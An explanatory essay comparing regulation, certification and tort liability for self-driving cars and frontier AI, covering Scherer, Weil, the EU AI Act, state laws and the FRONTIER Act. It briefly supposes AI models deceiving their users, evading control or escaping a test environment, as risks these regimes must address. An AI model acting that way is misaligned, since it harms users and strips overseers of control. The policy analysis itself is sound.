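Releasing the update to 5 per cent of the cars first would limit the harm, but those cars would drive only about 195,000 miles in a week. Even with a fault that bad, they would average 1.3 injury crashes, with roughly a one in four chance of none. The company would have to rely on earlier signs, such as sudden braking near bicycles. A smaller trial would also miss a fault that appeared only in rare conditions, such as thick fog, which every car might meet on the same morning after the full release.

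Companies can fix a whole fleet as quickly as they can introduce a fault into it. In May 2026 Waymo voluntarily paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no incidents at construction sites in Phoenix. A smaller operator that was short of money might wait for a crash or an order before doing the same.

If the faulty update injured 100 cyclists as badly as the first, their losses would total $200 million. Alphabet could pay that. In the United States, cyclists injured by the cars of a start-up with only the $5 million that California requires would recover a small fraction of their losses. British law requires unlimited motor insurance for personal injury, so insurers would have to pay the cyclists in full even if the maker went bankrupt. Those insurers would therefore have a strong reason to ask how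 the maker tests its updates. In most of the EU, insurers would also pay first, within the limits that national law allows.

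## Dividing the work for the most capable AI models

Regulators, insurers and courts can all check their opinion of a self-driving car against its crash record. Frontier models have no such record for the catastrophes that worry lawmakers most, so it matters more who judges the danger, and when. Someone has to make five decisions, and they need not all fall to the same institution: how much risk is tolerable, whether a developer may release a model, what care the developer owed in a case nobody foresaw, who compensates the victims, and when a model must come off the market.

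### What each institution knows

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compares legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislatures have the democratic authority to choose goals, but their members are generalists who can spend little time on any one technology. Agencies can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before an accident. Courts are best at establishing what happened in one event, partly because each side can force the other to hand over evidence. The Tesla trial over the Key Largo crash is an example.

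Scherer thinks courts are much worse at judging a whole technology. Jurors see the person a product injured and the feature that would have prevented the injury, but few of the people the product helped. Each side chooses its own experts. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, so they may concentrate on visible products such as self-driving cars even if other systems are more dangerous. The best-known suits so far concern a Tesla crash and the suicides of chatbot users. These harms are serious, but frontier AI laws address different ones.

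Agencies have weaknesses too. When a technology is new, the people who understand it best work for the companies developing it and can earn high salaries there. Experts on today's AI may misjudge the next kind. Writing a federal rule can also take so long that the product is obsolete by the time the rule takes effect.

Scherer also worried in 2016 that developers could build dangerous AI without anyone noticing, because research needed little physical infrastructure. This is less of a worry for frontier models now, because training them requires enormous data centres that few companies can afford. It still applies to people who modify a published model on their own computers.

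### A certificate that changes the liability rule

Scherer's proposed statute would create an agency to certify AI systems, but the agency could not ban uncertified ones. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Developers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and a victim could collect the full damages from any one of them.

This scheme works well if companies can pay for the harm they might cause, but the developer worth $1.75 trillion in the earlier calculation could not pay in full for a catastrophe. Without a certificate, it would spend $51.6 billion on care and expect to pay $10 billion in damages, or $61.6 billion in total. A certificate that required the ideal $69.1 billion of care would cost over $7 billion more, so the developer would not apply, even if courts always accepted the certificate as proof of care. An agency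 that asked for slightly less than $61.6 billion would attract the developer and cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.57 to about 0.21 per cent, still twice the ideal. A voluntary scheme can therefore help, but only if the agency accepts a lower standard than it would want.

Customers might supply the missing pressure to certify models, because a hospital or bank that used an uncertified model would share the strict liability. This would not influence a developer that used its most dangerous models only internally.

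Scherer would exempt approved testing in secure environments from strict liability, so that developers could gather evidence for the agency. If a worm escaped from such a test and ruined a factory's computers, the factory might then have to prove negligence. The exemption makes sense for most research, but some of the worst failures of a frontier model could happen during tests.

Two of Scherer's other ideas deal with the agency's own mistakes. If the companies behind a certified system were insolvent, victims could claim the unpaid damages from a fund run by the agency. The fund could cover damages owed by a failed medical device company, but not those from a $10 trillion disaster. The agency would also have to publish a report whenever someone won a negligence suit over a certified design, much as American investigators report on air accidents. It would then learn from lawsuits what it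 had missed, which few of the current bills provide for.

### Regulation first or liability first

Van der Merwe and colleagues also want both regulation and liability, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. They cite the limits on what companies can pay and harms that no individual could easily sue over, such as interference in an election. They also doubt that courts would find enough independent experts, because the leading researchers have close ties to the developers.

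They would still keep tort law after regulation arrived. A company finds it harder to influence dozens of state courts than one agency. The threat of damages also gives it a reason to obey rules that inspectors cannot easily check, and to do more than the rules require. They are wary even of shielding companies that meet a standard from liability, because the industry's safety practices could stop improving once they met it.

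Weil replied that liability should lead and regulation should fill the gaps. In Weil's view, the main problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, which liability corrects directly. Agencies know less about frontier models than the companies do. They also have to decide before release how strict to be, whereas a jury decides after a failure has revealed something about the system. No regulator can write rules that would make very capable models safe, since nobody yet knows how.

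Developers know more than regulators about their own models, but they can still misjudge the risks. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, yet misjudged how pilots would react. Liability relies on the developer's judgment of the risk as well as its knowledge. A regulator can also narrow the gap in knowledge if the law lets it test models and read internal results. It may know things that no single developer does, such as how rivals' models failed or which groups are trying to build biological weapons.

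Weil's point about timing is partly right, because a jury knows more after a scandal than a regulator did before release. Suppose 20 of every 100 models of a certain kind deceive their users. Within a year, 10 of those 20 cause a scandal, and so do four of the 80 honest models, for other reasons. The chance that a given model is deceptive is 20 per cent before release and 71 per cent (10 in 14) after a scandal. However, Weil's punitive damages depend on the risk before release, so jurors would have to set aside the 71 per cent and work out the 20, which hindsight makes difficult. The new information is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw the model, because that decision depends on future risk. California's regulator used a single accident in this way when it suspended Cruise.

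The argument about rules applies more strongly to detailed safety requirements than to approval. A regulator that grants approval does not have to know how to make a model safe, because the developer has to show that the model is safe. The regulator must still decide how much proof to demand, as Weil points out, and it may demand too much or too little. But it can allow a small trial and then reassess, while a jury can't consider a case until harm has occurred.

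Weil also argues that a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will follow a clearly worthwhile rule even if it isn't required to. This is doubtful when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. In the earlier calculation, spending another $1 billion on care would prevent about $5.4 billion of expected harm but save the developer only about $950 million, so the developer would not spend the money unless a rule required it to.

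Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses and requiring developers to buy insurance in proportion to what their models could do. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release its model. Weil admits that this mixes liability and regulation. It would also make insurers the gatekeepers, and Trout estimated that no company can obtain more than about $20 billion of cover. Requiring much more than that would in effect bar all but the richest developers from releasing their models, while requiring less would leave most of the damage from a catastrophe uninsured.

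Weil and Van der Merwe and colleagues disagree less than this exchange suggests. Weil accepts that regulation may be necessary to protect models from hostile governments' hackers and to deal with published weights, and that a developer abroad may never pay an American judgment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to handle a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues would require that developer to take certain precautions anyway, while Weil would rely on an insurer that is more cautious than the developer.

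### Approval at several stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much larger role for the regulator, modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. Any developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would need permission at more than one point.

Before training, the developer would predict how capable the model would be at several points during training. The regulator would authorise training only after checking the predictions, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. During training, the developer would test saved versions of the model. If one fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its forecast and perhaps strengthen its security. If the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly, the regulator could order a pause.

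While training continued, the developer and regulator would write a list of safety requirements and plan an experiment for each. The regulator would permit release if the model met every requirement, and would set conditions on how the developer could use and maintain it.

The forecasts are the best part of this proposal because they partly answer Weil's objection about knowledge. The regulator can check whether the developer's predictions come true without understanding the model better than the developer does, and without anyone being harmed. Developers also have reasons to forecast honestly, since a forecast that is too high requires expensive precautions and one that is too low may lead to a pause.

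Writing the list of requirements is much harder. One FAA rule requires a twin-engine airliner to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent during part of its take-off. Another requires emergency lights to last ten minutes. Engineers know why these numbers matter and how to measure them. No comparable limit exists for how often a model may deceive its user, and current tests would make it hard to prove that a model met one. The proposal lists this problem among the main obstacles, along with developers secretly using an unapproved model inside the company.

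The threshold may also miss dangerous models, because developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power as methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that the best language model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters, performed worse than one from late 2023 with only 7 billion.

The proposal relies too heavily on the FAA's record. It cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but that figure excludes foreign airlines and so omits the 346 people who died on 737 MAX aircraft that the FAA had certified.

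### Who can stop a release today

Nobody has this kind of approval power over frontier models in the United States, and the state laws do not create it.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer decides how much risk is tolerable and whether to release the model, and the state can penalize it for failing to follow its own framework.

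The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties for a second violation can reach $3 million.

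The original ban would not have created an approval system either, because the developer would still have made the first judgment. But it would have let the attorney general sue over the danger of a model, whereas the amended law mainly lets the state sue over what the developer disclosed or failed to do under its own plan.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside auditor from 2028. The auditor can find that a developer is not following its framework but cannot stop a release. None of the three states' laws lets victims sue a developer for violating it, so victims must rely on ordinary tort law, where the published frameworks and audit reports may be useful evidence.

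The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must test the model, reduce such risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

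*Certified Safe* exaggerates when it argues that a regulator that can force recalls is effectively an approval regulator, because companies will consult it before they release anything. American car regulators can order recalls, yet manufacturers release software updates without asking them. Recall power matters most to a company that expects the regulator to use it quickly, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

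A recall would also achieve little once a developer had published a model's weights. The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether the Commission could act if a model escaped from a test environment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), combines outside checks with an emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It developed from their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

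The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, which a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license. The requirement would apply to companies that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to respond with a plan, which the verifier would then assess.

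Congress would therefore decide how much risk is tolerable, and the verifiers would apply its decision. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could meet this standard even if its developer skipped a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and cause $100 billion in expected harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut that harm to $10 billion. The model would pass without the precaution. In Shavell's economic model, the developer should keep adding precautions as long as each one prevents more harm than it costs. A regulation could require verifiers to check whether any cheap precaution was missing, but the bill's definition does not.

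A verifier could not block a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as the model helping with a weapon or evading control.

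The order would go through the following steps:

- The secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final one.
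- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding of danger.

Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, no judge would normally rule on whether the evidence had justified it. This would let the government act quickly but create a real risk of abuse, though the bill would also require the secretary to notify Congress within three days.

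The order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June.

When tests are inconclusive, the emergency power leaves the public to bear the risk, while approval makes developers wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that tests can prove six of those dangerous and half of the other 90 safe. The emergency power would stop six of the dangerous models and let four through. An approval system that required proof of safety would stop all ten, but it would also hold back 45 safe models until better evidence was available. Tests of frontier models can seldom rule out a danger, so this trade-off arises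 in practice.

The bill also lets the under secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed smaller training runs to produce dangerous models, the regulator would have to ask Congress to include them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the courts

Victims could still sue developers under ordinary state tort law, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. An audit report could help them, especially if the developer had ignored one of its recommendations.

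The verifiers, however, would be almost immune. People suing over a catastrophe could claim only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations could not be held liable. Under a rule like this, women with PIP implants would have had little chance against TÜV Rheinland, which was at fault for missing warning signs. The immunity would prevent lawsuits from bankrupting a small evaluator or leading it to reject safe models. But the developer would choose and retain the verifier, and the main penalty deterring the verifier from being lenient would be the loss of its licence.

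The version introduced in July would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would probably have survived, since it concerns payment for harm. A claim that a developer had failed to warn the public would have been less certain to survive. The developer could have relied on *Riegel* to argue that the claim imposed a state disclosure requirement, and the victim could have replied that the duty to warn was a general one.

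Opposition to displacing state laws was already strong when the June draft appeared. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was harmful overall because it would displace state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. Technology companies argue that differing state laws are expensive. Their trade group CCIA estimated that displacing state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

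On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revision would make the federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The change would be a major improvement for anyone who wants courts and states to correct a weak federal standard. It could also lead to new disputes, since a judge might have to decide whether a state's different kind of audit was more protective.

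### The other drafts, and the November elections

Anthropic's own draft, called AEGIS, would use courts earlier. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block a model, and could do so only for risks above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A judge would examine the government's evidence before the developer had to stop, which would protect companies from a commerce secretary who wants to punish a critic or help a competitor. But a generalist judge would have to decide a technical question quickly, with experts from both sides, which Scherer considers a weakness of courts. If the developer published the model's weights before the judge ruled, the order would come too late.

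The Senate negotiators considered combining these approaches. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that their duty of care would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that developers could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and could send auditors to test their products.

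Under the Senate proposal, the secretary could decide what counts as reasonable care before an accident, while the developer could still act, whereas a jury in a negligence suit decides this afterward. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and Stan described who would run the safety tests as the main dispute. If Congress let victims rely on the new duty, a breach could help them prove negligence. But the proposal would also displace state laws on some of the same risks, so its wording would determine whether victims could still sue.

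On 14 September President Trump suggested that the government already had enough power over AI companies, so he seemed unlikely to sign a bill. By the end of the month the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections.

The October House draft would make it easier to sue developers but would not restrict model releases. It could help a patient or a cyclist who cannot prove what went wrong inside a model, but it would do much less about a catastrophe.

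None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed expires when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, which probably improves the chances of a version that preserves stronger state laws and lawsuits. The Senate and the president would still have to agree.

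The table shows who would make each decision. "Developer" means that no public body has to agree first.

| Proposal or law | Tolerable risk | Release | Reasonable care in an unforeseen case | Compensation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | Legislature sets goals, agency sets standards | Developer; the certificate is optional | Courts for certified systems; irrelevant for others | Courts, with an agency fund if companies cannot pay | Developer |
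| Van der Merwe and colleagues | Regulator | Regulator, if the law requires a licence | Courts | Courts | Not specified |
| Weil | Developer, which pays for the risk | Developer, if it can insure | Irrelevant, because liability is strict | Courts | Developer |
| *Certified Safe* | Regulator | Regulator, after also approving training | Courts, under existing law | Courts, under existing law | Regulator |
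| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developer | Developer | Courts | Courts | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Provider, subject to the Commission's review | Provider | National courts | National courts | Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress defines it, licensed verifiers apply it | Developer, unless the commerce secretary suspends the model | State courts | State courts, but almost never from verifiers | Commerce secretary, with later court review |
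| AEGIS draft | Congress sets the threshold, a federal court applies it | Developer, unless a federal court blocks it | Courts, unless the law displaces state claims | Courts, unless the law displaces state claims | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Senate draft | Commerce secretary, under a duty of care | Developer, unless the government blocks it | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
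| House liability draft | No change | No change | Courts | Courts, with easier claims | No change |
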